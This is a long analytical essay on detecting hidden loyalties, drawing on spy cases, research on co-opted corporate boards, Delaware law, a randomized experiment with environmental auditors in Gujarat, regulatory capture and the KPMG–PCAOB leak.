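
| Spy | Position | Main motive | Time undetected | What exposed the spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Hanssen | FBI counterintelligence supervisor | Money, excitement and a wish to feel important | 21 years, with long breaks | Information from a source |
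| Aldrich Ames | CIA officer in Soviet counterintelligence | Money | Nearly 9 years | Lists of who had access, and bank records |
| Kim Philby | Head of British intelligence's anti-Soviet section | Communism | 11 years in the service before serious suspicion, and 12 more before confirmation | Two associates' escape, then a friend's report and a defector's clues |
| Ana Montes | Senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Opposition to US policy in Latin America | 16 years | Clues about an unidentified Cuban agent |
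| Nathan Laatsch | IT specialist in the DIA's Insider Threat Division | Opposition to the US administration | Weeks at most | A tip and an undercover operation |

**Aldrich Ames** was responsible for monitoring the CIA's recruitment of Soviet officials when he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985. His reports led to at least ten deaths and earned him about $1.4 million, according to *Cold war spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997). The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the case in a 1994 report. He had paid cash for a $540,000 house, and a colleague reported his spending in 1989, but the inquiry into his finances moved slowly. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991.

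In 1992 CIA investigators noticed that Aldrich Ames had made large bank deposits soon after authorised meetings with a Soviet diplomat, but the joint FBI–CIA team's final March 1993 report listed him only as one of 40 CIA employees with access to the lost cases. The report had no comparable list of FBI employees. The FBI opened an investigation of Ames that year and arrested him in February 1994. Some later accounts say a Russian source also helped expose him.

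**Kim Philby** had been a Soviet agent for six years when he joined Britain's foreign intelligence service in 1940. In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet officer in Istanbul, offered to identify Soviet agents in Britain, including one in counterintelligence. The service gave the case to Philby. He warned Moscow and travelled slowly to Istanbul. By the time he arrived, Soviet officials had taken Volkov away.

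Philby came under suspicion in 1951, after his fellow agents Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean fled to Moscow. He had to resign, but nobody could prove his guilt, and the foreign secretary publicly cleared him in 1955. In 1962 an old friend, Flora Solomon, told British security that he had tried to recruit her in the 1930s. A former colleague confronted him in Beirut in January 1963, and he escaped to the Soviet Union.

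**Ana Montes** was already working for Cuba when she joined the DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, in 1985. She passed a polygraph test in 1994. Two years later a colleague reported doubts about her, and a DIA investigator interviewed her but found too little to act on. In 2000 the same investigator learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent and matched the FBI's clues to her. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. She pleaded guilty and received a 25-year sentence.

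**Nathan Laatsch** worked from 2019 in the DIA division that looks for disloyal employees. In early 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government and offered it classified information because he did not share the values of the US administration. The trade site ClearanceJobs reports that the recipient informed the Americans. Laatsch had sent photographs of two of his identity cards. He had blacked out his name and face, but investigators identified him from other details on one of the cards.

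An FBI agent then posed as an official of the foreign government. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* (2025), Laatsch copied secrets onto a notepad at his desk, carried the notes out in his clothing and left a thumb drive in a park. He asked for citizenship and said he did not need money. The FBI had already been investigating him for weeks when he told the agent that his colleagues could not easily open a case on him, because they would have to change his access permissions "and I'd notice".

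Agents arrested him on 29 May 2025. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 to transmitting national defence information and faces up to life in prison, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* (2026). The court has set sentencing for 27 January 2027.

### Do tips expose more spies than screening does?

The Inspector General's office called the recruitment of sources in hostile intelligence services the most valuable tool for identifying moles. The cases above mostly support this, if reports from friends and friendly governments also count. Sources or reports of these kinds exposed Hanssen, Philby and Laatsch. The Ames and Montes cases support it less clearly, because investigators had to combine clues with bank or personnel records. Aragoncillo's exposure began with another agency's inquiry about something else. Screening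 has a poor record in these cases. Ames, Montes and Aragoncillo passed four polygraph tests between them. Hanssen's case is weaker evidence about screening, because the FBI barely screened him.

Six well-known cases are a small and unrepresentative sample, so larger studies are a better test. Taylor and Snow collected 139 cases of Americans charged with spying during or just after the Cold War. Money was the main motive in 55% of them and ideology in 24%. Many were caught trying to sell secrets to undercover FBI agents posing as Soviet officers. One soldier telephoned the Soviet embassy to offer defence information, and the FBI intercepted the call.

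PERSEREC, a US defence research centre, keeps a larger database. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) used it to study 209 people, 67 of whom had begun spying since 1990. In this recent group, 60% volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy, and the authorities stopped about a quarter before they passed anything on. Spies therefore seem to run a high risk of being caught when they first make contact. Clumsy spies may be especially likely to be caught then, which would make them overrepresented in the data. The study's executive summary doesn't compare tips with screening as ways of catching spies.

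It does suggest a limit to financial checks. In the recent group, 68% received no payment. Even if everyone the authorities stopped before they passed on information was unpaid, about four in ten of the group still passed on information without being paid. A search for unexplained cash would find nothing in these cases. However, the database also covers leakers and people who broke export laws, so the figure may be lower for spies in the ordinary sense.

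Even a full count of how spies were caught could be misleading, because screening may work mainly by keeping people from spying at all. Suppose 100 officials would be willing to spy, and screening deters or rejects 40 of them. Of the 60 who go ahead, screening catches five, tips expose 15, and 40 are never discovered. A researcher would see 20 cases and credit tips with three-quarters of them, although screening had stopped 45 people, three times as many as tips had.

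These numbers are invented, but Hanssen gave some support to the idea behind them. He told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, and that proper financial disclosure would have deterred him most. A convicted spy has reasons to blame his employer's weak security, and Hanssen was not being cautious when he approached the GRU officer in 1993. Still, his claim fits his decision to stop spying in 1991, when the risk rose.

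Every dataset of spies leaves out the undiscovered ones, as Taylor and Snow acknowledge of theirs. The authorities knew nothing of Hanssen's first period of spying until he told them after his arrest. If he had stopped for good in 1981, he would probably have retired undetected. An internal FBI study in the late 1980s concluded that there had been two moles in the FBI before 1964, but it ended before examining the losses of the 1980s. Any list of known spies probably understates the average time spies go undetected, because the most successful ones aren't on it.

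### The harm done by suspicion

James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, had been a friend of Philby's and had lunched with him regularly in Washington. In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected and told the CIA that the Soviets had an agent in its ranks. He said the agent had worked in Germany, was code-named "Sasha" and had a surname beginning with K. Angleton trusted Golitsyn and let him see CIA files to help find the mole.

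David Wise's *Molehunt* (1992) describes what followed. Investigators examined dozens of officers, many of them because they had a Slavic background or had served in Germany. Peter Karlow, who had lost a leg in the Second World War, fitted the description and had to resign in 1963. Paul Garbler, the CIA's first station chief in Moscow, was posted to Trinidad without knowing why. Richard Kovich, who had handled important Soviet sources, stopped receiving promotions. None of these three was a spy, and all eventually received payments after Congress allowed the CIA in 1980 to compensate such officers.

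The suspicion also damaged the CIA's work. Golitsyn had warned that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him, so the CIA treated new Soviet volunteers as likely fakes, and its operations against the Soviet Union slowed badly. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, spent more than three years in CIA detention without trial. The agency later accepted him as genuine and hired him as a consultant. Angleton's share of responsibility for the detention is disputed.

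The hunt found no Soviet mole among the CIA's staff officers. The best candidate for "Sasha" was Igor Orlov, a former contract agent in Germany, whom prosecutors never charged. One of Angleton's investigators eventually argued that Angleton was the mole. There was no good evidence for this theory, but it followed from the same reasoning that someone senior must have been protecting the spy, and Angleton was best placed to do so.

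Larry Wu-Tai Chin, a CIA translator, was spying for China throughout this period. The mole hunters were looking for a Soviet agent who matched Golitsyn's description, and Chin did not. The FBI arrested him in 1985, after a Chinese defector provided a lead that led investigators to evidence that stood up in court. Golitsyn, whose account had misled the mole hunters, was also a defector.

Brian Kelley's experience was similar on a smaller scale. The CIA put him on leave for more than a year, and FBI agents questioned members of his family. Very few people with access to secrets ever spy, so a suspect who merely fits a profile is probably innocent. Investigators can guard against this mistake by asking in advance what evidence would clear a suspect, and by continuing to investigate other people until they have direct evidence against someone.

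Fear of false accusations can also make spies harder to detect. After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's National Security Division proposed random polygraph tests. The FBI's leaders refused, largely because they worried about wrongly marking loyal employees as spies, so Hanssen never had to take one. Some supervisors in the Ames and Hanssen cases also told the Inspector General's office that they had avoided influencing espionage investigations because they might be suspects themselves. In 2003 the FBI adopted a written policy on who must stand aside from such investigations.

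## Do hidden ties change what company boards and auditors decide?

Company directors are easier to study than spies, who can be studied only if they are caught, because directors' careers, schools and charity work are on record for thousands of companies. The ties in those records are rarely secret. A director who sits on a charity's board with the chief executive may make no effort to hide it, but a shareholder who reads that the director is "independent" probably won't know. Most research on boards therefore tests whether oversight is softer when directors have ties that the official label doesn't take into account, which is a weaker condition than undisclosed loyalty.

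### Who counts as an independent director?

With a few exceptions, companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq must have a majority of independent directors. On both exchanges, certain ties automatically rule a director out as independent. On the New York exchange, these include having worked for the company in the past three years, having a close relative who was an executive there, and having received more than $120,000 from it in a year on top of director's fees. Similar limits cover links to the company's auditor and large payments between the company and the director's own employer. The board must then decide whether any other relationship compromises the director.

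The first step covers jobs, money and family. Friendship, a shared past and gratitude for the board seat come up only in the second step, when directors judge one another based on what each discloses. The SEC alleged that James Craigie, a Church & Dwight director, passed this step for years by leaving a close friendship off his questionnaires.

In *It pays to have friends* (2009), Hwang and Kim looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at Fortune 100 companies, such as a shared university, military service or home region. Under the conventional test, which counts only financial and family ties, 87% of boards were independent. When social ties also counted, the figure fell to 62%. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives significantly less, and tied both pay and dismissal more closely to performance. However, some of these "ties" may be no more than similar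 backgrounds, since two people from the same region may never have met.

Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, used stricter definitions and a much larger sample of 2,083 American companies from 2000 to 2007. They counted a tie if the director and the chief executive:

- currently served together at another company, usually on its board
- had worked for the same company in the past
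- had graduated from the same school within a year of each other
- both held active roles in the same club, charity or other organisation

About 16% of directors had at least one such tie in a given year, and 69% of those directors were formally independent. Companies whose rules protected management from shareholders were more likely to appoint directors with ties to the chief executive. Boards with many ties also approved worse acquisitions. Takeover bids by these companies cost their own shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than bids by other companies.

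### Directors who owe the chief executive their seat

A director may feel indebted to a chief executive without any earlier connection. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured this possibility with a simple ratio:

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors.

Chief executives usually have some say in who joins the board, so directors who join after a chief executive takes office may feel indebted to that person. Co-option is the share of the board made up of these directors. If six of ten directors joined after the chief executive took office, co-option is 0.6. A second version of the measure weights directors by their years of service, on the assumption that influence grows with time. If those six have served two years each and the other four have served ten years each, the weighted figure is 12/52, or 0.23.

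Coles and colleagues applied the measure to companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1996 to 2010. The average board had a co-option of 0.47, although 69% of directors were formally independent. When co-option was one standard deviation higher, or about three more co-opted directors on a board of ten, the link between poor share returns and the chief executive being forced out was almost two-thirds weaker. The chief executive also earned about 7% more, or roughly $345,000 a year, and the company invested about 3% more in physical assets.

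Formal independence made little difference if a director had joined the board after the chief executive. These "co-opted" independent directors were associated with weaker oversight on most measures, while independent directors who had joined earlier were associated with stronger oversight. This may explain why earlier researchers struggled to show that independent directors improve companies.

The dismissal result depends on a crude measure. Companies often describe a sacking as a resignation, so Coles and colleagues treated every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out. Someone who left at 55 for a better job would count. Their figures also show that, at average share returns, forced departures were more common on co-opted boards. That may only reflect timing, because co-option builds up during a chief executive's tenure and a dismissal comes at the end of it. Still,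 it is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which loyal directors protect the chief executive.

### Weaker checks or better advice?

Companies with close-knit boards differ from others in ways that could explain results attributed to those ties. In Fracassi and Tate's sample, companies with many ties had average assets of $21.8 billion, compared with $7.6 billion for the rest, and they carried more debt. Companies also tend to add independent directors when they are struggling, which can make independence look useless or even harmful.

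Fracassi and Tate dealt with this by studying directors who died or reached the company's mandatory retirement age, since neither event should depend on how the company is doing. Their sample had 151 such departures that broke a tie with the chief executive and 816 that did not. They measured each company's value as the ratio of its assets' market value to their book value. This ratio rose about 7% more in the years after a tied director left than in the years after an untied director left.

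That is a large effect for one director, and the evidence for it is not very strong. The result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and values had begun to rise before the tied directors left. Fracassi and Tate point out that an ill director may have stopped taking part before dying, which is plausible, but most of the departures were retirements. The gain was clearest at companies where shareholders had weak rights, as one would expect if other checks can make up for a friendly board, but the difference between those companies and the rest was not statistically significant.

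Coles and colleagues instead used a 2002 rule change, when the stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new directors, who had by definition joined after the chief executive. The reform was meant to strengthen oversight, but it also raised co-option, for reasons unrelated to each company's performance. With this approach, they still found a clear effect on pay, but the effect on dismissals was only marginally significant and the effect on investment was not significant.

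Chief executives seem to have kept friendly colleagues around them despite the new rules. Fracassi and Tate found that the share of directors with ties to the chief executive did not change significantly after the reform. Kim and Lu (*Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, 2016) found that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their top executives. This did not happen at companies whose new independent directors had social ties to the chief executive, which suggests that friendly directors and friendly executives can substitute for each other.

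None of this proves that friendly directors are bad for a company overall. Boards advise as well as supervise, and the economists Adams and Ferreira have argued that chief executives may hold back information from directors who could use it against them. A powerful chief executive may also appoint acquaintances because they are easier to judge than strangers. Fracassi and Tate doubt that this is the whole explanation, because powerful chief executives also favoured people they knew only through clubs and charities, where business ability is harder to judge.

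The best evidence for the positive view comes from research and development. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links co-option to more innovation, measured by patents and citations, and finds that formally independent co-opted directors account for most of the effect. At the same companies, chief executives' pay and dismissal depended less on performance. Coles and colleagues had interpreted a similar pattern as weak oversight, but it could also encourage innovation, because a chief executive who expects to lose the job after one bad year has little reason to fund research that might take ten years to produce results. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, presents both interpretations.

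Both findings could be true, but of different companies. A drug developer may gain from a patient board, while a company making a string of overpriced acquisitions probably does not. More patents also may not mean more value for shareholders. On balance, the studies make it likely that ties soften supervision, especially over pay, but they do not settle whether shareholders lose as a result. Nor can they be used to judge a particular director, since a co-opted director may still be strict. Co-option is also not a hidden tie, because the date a director joined the board is public.

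### How Delaware courts judge friendship

Courts must judge individual directors, so averages are of little use to them. Delaware law governs most large American companies. The state's courts have long accepted that friendship can compromise a director, but they have disagreed about how close the friendship must be. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court held that it was not enough for directors to move in the same social circles as the controlling shareholder, attend the same weddings and call one another friends.

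*Sandys v. Pincus* (2016) had a different outcome. A shareholder of the games company Zynga sued on the company's behalf, alleging that Mark Pincus, its founder and controlling shareholder, and other insiders had sold about $237 million of shares while they had unfavourable information about the business. Normally a shareholder must first ask the board to bring such a case, unless the complaint contains specific facts that create a reasonable doubt about whether a majority of the directors could decide impartially.

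One Zynga director and her husband owned an aeroplane jointly with Pincus. The court reasoned that few people share a plane and that doing so takes money, planning and regular cooperation, so it was fair to infer a close friendship. Two other directors were partners in an investment firm that held about 9% of Zynga. The court gave considerable weight to the board's earlier decision that these two did not qualify as independent under Nasdaq's rules. With one judge dissenting, the court let the case go ahead, without finding that the allegations were true or that any friendship had influenced a decision.

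Most of the ties Fracassi and Tate counted, such as a past employer in common, would be much weaker than a shared plane. The courts therefore step in only for the strongest ties that researchers study. This is understandable, because disqualifying every director with a mutual acquaintance would leave many boards with no one eligible to decide.

In March 2025 Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21, which protects certain conflicted deals from challenge. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that directors, officers and controlling shareholders are safe from damages and other court remedies if a deal meets the law's conditions. Deals usually qualify through approval by an informed committee of disinterested directors or by disinterested minority shareholders, though some deals need both.

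The law also requires courts to presume that a director of a listed company is disinterested in any deal to which the director is not a party, if the board has determined that the director meets the exchange's independence rules. When the deal involves a controlling shareholder, the board must also have applied those rules to the director's relationship with that shareholder. Anyone challenging the presumption needs "substantial and particularized facts" that show a material interest or relationship.

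In *Sandys*, failing the exchange's test counted against two directors. Under Senate Bill 21, passing it now weighs heavily in a director's favour, even though much the same test let through many socially tied boards in Hwang and Kim's study. Friendship can still be a material relationship under the new law, and a jointly owned plane might still be enough to rebut the presumption in the director's favour. The harder task for a shareholder is finding out about the plane. The law also narrowed the company records that shareholders can usually inspect. These still include directors' independence questionnaires, which help only if directors answer them fully.

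The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments on 27 February 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of Clearway Energy, had challenged the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder and argued that the new law was unconstitutional on two grounds. The court rejected both, holding that the law did not unlawfully take away the power of Delaware's business court to grant fair remedies, and that the legislature could extinguish claims that had already arisen. Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* notes that the amendments apply even to older deals, unless a case about the deal had finished or was pending by 17 February 2025.

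### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has assigned directors to companies at random, so doubts about cause and effect remain in all the research on boards. The strongest causal evidence comes from a two-year experiment on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

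Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the regulator. On paper, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable.

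The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The other half got a package of changes:

- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- **Payment:** auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
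- **Re-checks:** independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported particulates, a common air pollutant, at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit in 73% of those plants. The engineers found only 19% of the plants in that range, and 59% over the limit. The auditors had been inventing readings just under the limit, which let plants pass without looking suspiciously clean.

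| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The package cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the gap between 39% and 14% shows that some auditors still understated their particulate readings.

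Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It rarely threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off for a small violation, but usually did one or the other when a reading was more than ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also enlarged the average effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

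### Which change made the auditors honest?

The experiment cannot show how much each change mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change would be much weaker alone. Without re-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee without doing better work, and if auditors had not been assigned, plants would still have been free to look for a lenient one.

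Accuracy pay started a year later than the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This comparison is not randomized, so something else could have changed at the same time. Re-checks may also have had a separate effect. Audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old system after engineers recently re-checked one of their readings there, but Duflo and colleagues treat this result as tentative.

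Duflo and colleagues could more firmly rule out the explanation that the new system simply attracted firms that were more honest. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Comparing each firm with itself, the researchers found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The same comparison using the gap between audits and re-checks pointed the same way, but with fewer readings it was not statistically significant. An audit firm could also employ several teams, so different people may have taken the readings under the two systems.

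The audit firms' behaviour looks like dependence on whoever hired them, not a secret allegiance. If they had wanted to protect polluters in general, they would have had the same reason to lie under both systems. Instead, they lied mostly for plants that could replace them and told the truth about the others. An auditor strongly loyal to one plant might have behaved differently, but random assignment would rarely have sent them there.

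The auditors' dependence was also in the open, since the rules let plants choose and pay their auditors, and the regulator knew this. The auditors concealed the true readings, perhaps often with the plant's tacit agreement, which would make it collusion. But an investigator looking for secret friendships or unexplained payments might have found only ordinary invoices.

The audited party hired the auditor in every market for outside audits that Duflo and colleagues knew of. Their results may not apply to company accounts, where an auditor needs years to learn a client's books and has a more valuable reputation to lose. They followed the new system for only two years, and warn that its benefits could shrink if the engineers doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

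## When does a regulator secretly serve the industry it regulates?

Gujarat's polluting plants had power over their auditors because the plants hired and paid them. A company has no such power over its regulator, whose staff work for the government. When a regulator serves the industry anyway, people usually call it capture. But capture can happen openly, and a regulator's employee can secretly serve one company even when the agency itself isn't captured.

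### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit, whereas a common view at the time was that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A government can pay an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices, and politicians want votes and money in return. The industry tends to win because each firm stands to gain a lot, while each customer loses too little to be worth organising over.

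In one test of his theory, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways competed with lorries and wanted strict limits, while farmers who used lorries wanted loose ones. Limits tended to be looser where farms had more lorries, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, since lorries competed less well on those routes. The pattern fits the theory, but it reveals nothing about hidden loyalties, because legislators who openly listened to farmers would have set the same limits.

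Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, whose definition of capture requires "intent and action" by the industry, wanted better evidence than a rule that happens to suit somebody. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a book they edited, a person who alleges capture has to show that:

- the public interest required a particular policy, stated clearly enough for others to dispute
- the actual policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
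- the industry meant to cause this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it

Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation at all, and weak when regulation still helps the public but less than it should.

Intent is the hardest part to prove because companies seldom write down that they are trying to improperly influence a regulator, so a test that requires it will miss some real capture. A looser test would be worse, because every regulator who sides with an industry on the merits would count as captured.

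The test evaluates a policy, so it can miss an undisclosed loyalty. For example, an agency with sound policies can still employ a bribed inspector.

### Four routes of influence

An industry can influence a regulator through payment, the hope of a later job, a shared outlook or control of information. Only some of these depend on secrecy, and those that do are hidden from different people.

| Route | What outsiders can usually see | What may stay hidden, and from whom |
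|---|---|---|
| Payment | Perhaps a lawful contract | The amount or purpose, from the public, colleagues and whoever appoints the regulator |
| Hope of a later job | The move, once it happens | The hope and any early approaches, from the agency |
| Shared outlook | Speeches, decisions and career histories | Often nothing, though regulators may not notice the influence themselves |
| Dependence on the industry's information | That the regulator relies on company data | Whatever the company leaves out, from the regulator as well as the public |

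A shared outlook can form without anyone planning it. An analysis on ProMarket found that none of the lawyers it identified in the SEC's enforcement division in 2015 left to represent shareholders in traditional lawsuits against companies, and only five of those there in 2019 had done such work before. The analysis suggests "cultural capture" as a possible explanation, but pay or a preference for certain kinds of work might also explain the pattern. Whatever the cause, the pattern isn't hidden, because an outsider could look up the lawyers' career histories.

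A regulator that depends on a company for information can be deceived by it. An agency that sets electricity prices, for example, must work from the electricity company's own accounts. Ohio's utilities commission let the electricity company FirstEnergy collect extra money from customers to modernise its grid, then hired consultants to check how it had spent the money. According to Signal Akron, one of the consultants later testified that FirstEnergy had pooled the money with other funds, so nobody could tell whether it had gone to the grid. Even a perfectly loyal regulator would have had the same difficulty tracing it.

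### Does the hope of a later job make regulators lenient?

Many officials go on to work for the firms they once regulated, or for those firms' lawyers. Movement between regulators and industry, in either direction, is called the revolving door. Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* reports that the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 789 notices in five years from former SEC staff who planned to represent clients before the agency. Some filed within days of leaving.

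The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied examiners at the US patent office, who decide whether to grant patents. Law firms file many of the applications and also hire examiners. According to a summary by the law firm Boult, the data covered more than 10,000 examiners and a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

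This could have an innocent explanation. Examiners who leave may be more generous to everyone, or may join firms that file better applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann addressed the first possibility by comparing decisions made by the same examiner. The second seems unlikely because later inventors cited the favoured patents less often, which suggests that those patents were worse than average. The favoured patents also had broader scope. In one set of estimates, examiners removed 1.42 fewer claims from applications by their future employers, although Tabakovic and Wollmann note that some estimates of this kind are sensitive to extreme values.

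A firm might also hire an examiner because the examiner was lenient with it in the past, even if the examiner never had a job in mind. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that were near the one that hired the examiner but never hired the examiner themselves. An examiner who hopes to settle in a particular city has a reason to please several firms there. They report in a summary for the Cato Institute that examiners showed these nearby firms much of the same leniency. Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018) notes that examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no similar bias, so fondness for a city is an unlikely cause. The effect was also strongest in years when firms were hiring.

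Together, these results make it likely that job prospects influenced decisions. They do not show whether examiners knew this or whether any firm asked for favours, so they do not establish the industry intent that Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

Research on SEC lawyers mostly suggests the opposite. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tracked 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether a criminal case ran alongside the civil one, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

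In cases with damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won larger amounts than their colleagues. The two groups did not differ on the other measures. The pattern was stronger for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC, where one might have expected the most leniency. Compared with joining a typical firm, joining one at the 75th percentile for such work was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

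Better lawyers may both win more and get better job offers. deHaan and colleagues doubt that skill explains everything, because lawyers who left for firms without an SEC practice were not unusually tough. They also found some signs of leniency. Among lawyers who left for firms with an SEC practice, certain outcomes were weaker when the lawyer had worked near senior officials in Washington or when the new firm employed many former SEC staff.

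### How both findings can be true

An official who wants a job has a reason to show what the employer wants. Some employers want expertise, and a lawyer can show that by winning hard cases. Others want access and goodwill, which an official can offer by being accommodating. The exceptions in the SEC study fit this account fairly well, since contacts probably matter most in Washington and at firms full of former colleagues.

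The two jobs also differ in who benefits from leniency. An examiner who approves a weak application does the firm that filed it a direct favour, in one of a million decisions that few people will ever look at. An SEC lawyer who is hard on a company may not hurt a future employer, because companies that fear the SEC need defence lawyers. The lawyer's toughness is also visible in court.

An important limitation of the SEC study is that it covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges. Suppose a lawyer investigates 20 companies, quietly drops three because a future employer represents them, and wins unusually high damages from the other 17. The data would contain only the 17, and the lawyer would look tough. deHaan and colleagues could not see dropped investigations, so they looked for indirect evidence. Dropping a case is harder when the press is watching, so lawyers who wanted to do favours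 in such cases would have to go easy on the charges instead. The researchers found no difference between cases with more and less media attention. This is mildly reassuring, but it cannot replace records of dropped investigations.

Former officials may also benefit from colleagues still at the agency. When the SEC finds something unclear in a company's filings, it sends a comment letter, and the company may have to amend them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (2023) reports that companies using former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending their filings than companies using other lawyers. The result came from lawyers who had left the SEC more recently. The researchers attribute this to friends still at the agency, but recent leavers also know best what its staff currently want to read.

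*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research inconclusive on whether departures weaken SEC enforcement, and that still seems fair. The patent study shows that the hope of a job can bias decisions. The SEC study makes it unlikely that this happens to every official who later changes sides. As with company directors, though, averages cannot show whether a particular person is compromised, and the leaks from America's audit regulator came from just three of its employees.

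### How KPMG learned which audits inspectors would check

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audits of American public companies. It keeps its choice of audits secret until it notifies the audit firm, since a firm that knew in advance could tidy up those files and neglect the rest. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits (46%) by KPMG, one of the largest audit firms. The rate had been 34% a year earlier, and KPMG made improvement a priority.

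The SEC's order *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) gives the fullest account of what followed. KPMG admitted the facts in it, but the order's findings do not bind anyone else, including the individuals it names.

According to the order, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected its audits. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, he copied confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year. At lunch on his first day, his new colleagues asked him about inspections. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner, told him the next day to remember who paid him and to be "completely loyal to KPMG and KPMG only". Within days, Sweet gave the list to his superior, Thomas Whittle. KPMG had already locked most of the relevant audit files by then, and no one appears to have altered them because of the list.

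Cynthia Holder, a friend of Sweet's, was still an inspections leader at the PCAOB. In May 2015 she sent him a confidential document while he was urging KPMG to hire her. The next month she told him that the PCAOB had cancelled an inspection. KPMG hired her that summer.

The third employee, Jeffrey Wada, stayed at the PCAOB. In March 2016 he learned that he had missed a promotion and complained angrily to a colleague. On 28 March he called Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) alleged that he was seeking a job at KPMG when he leaked information.

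This list arrived after KPMG had issued its reports on these clients, but within the 45 days that professional standards gave it to assemble the final files. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the files for seven of the banks and suggested changes. David Britt, another partner, disguised the review by telling colleagues that it was routine work on all 35 banks in a monitoring programme.

That year's inspections did not criticize how KPMG had audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, which had been a regular weakness. The PCAOB cited two of the reviewed audits as successes worth learning from. After the leak was discovered, it inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in the same area in six of them. The original inspectors could have been entirely honest and careful, just as the loyal members of a panel can be when its target has been warned.

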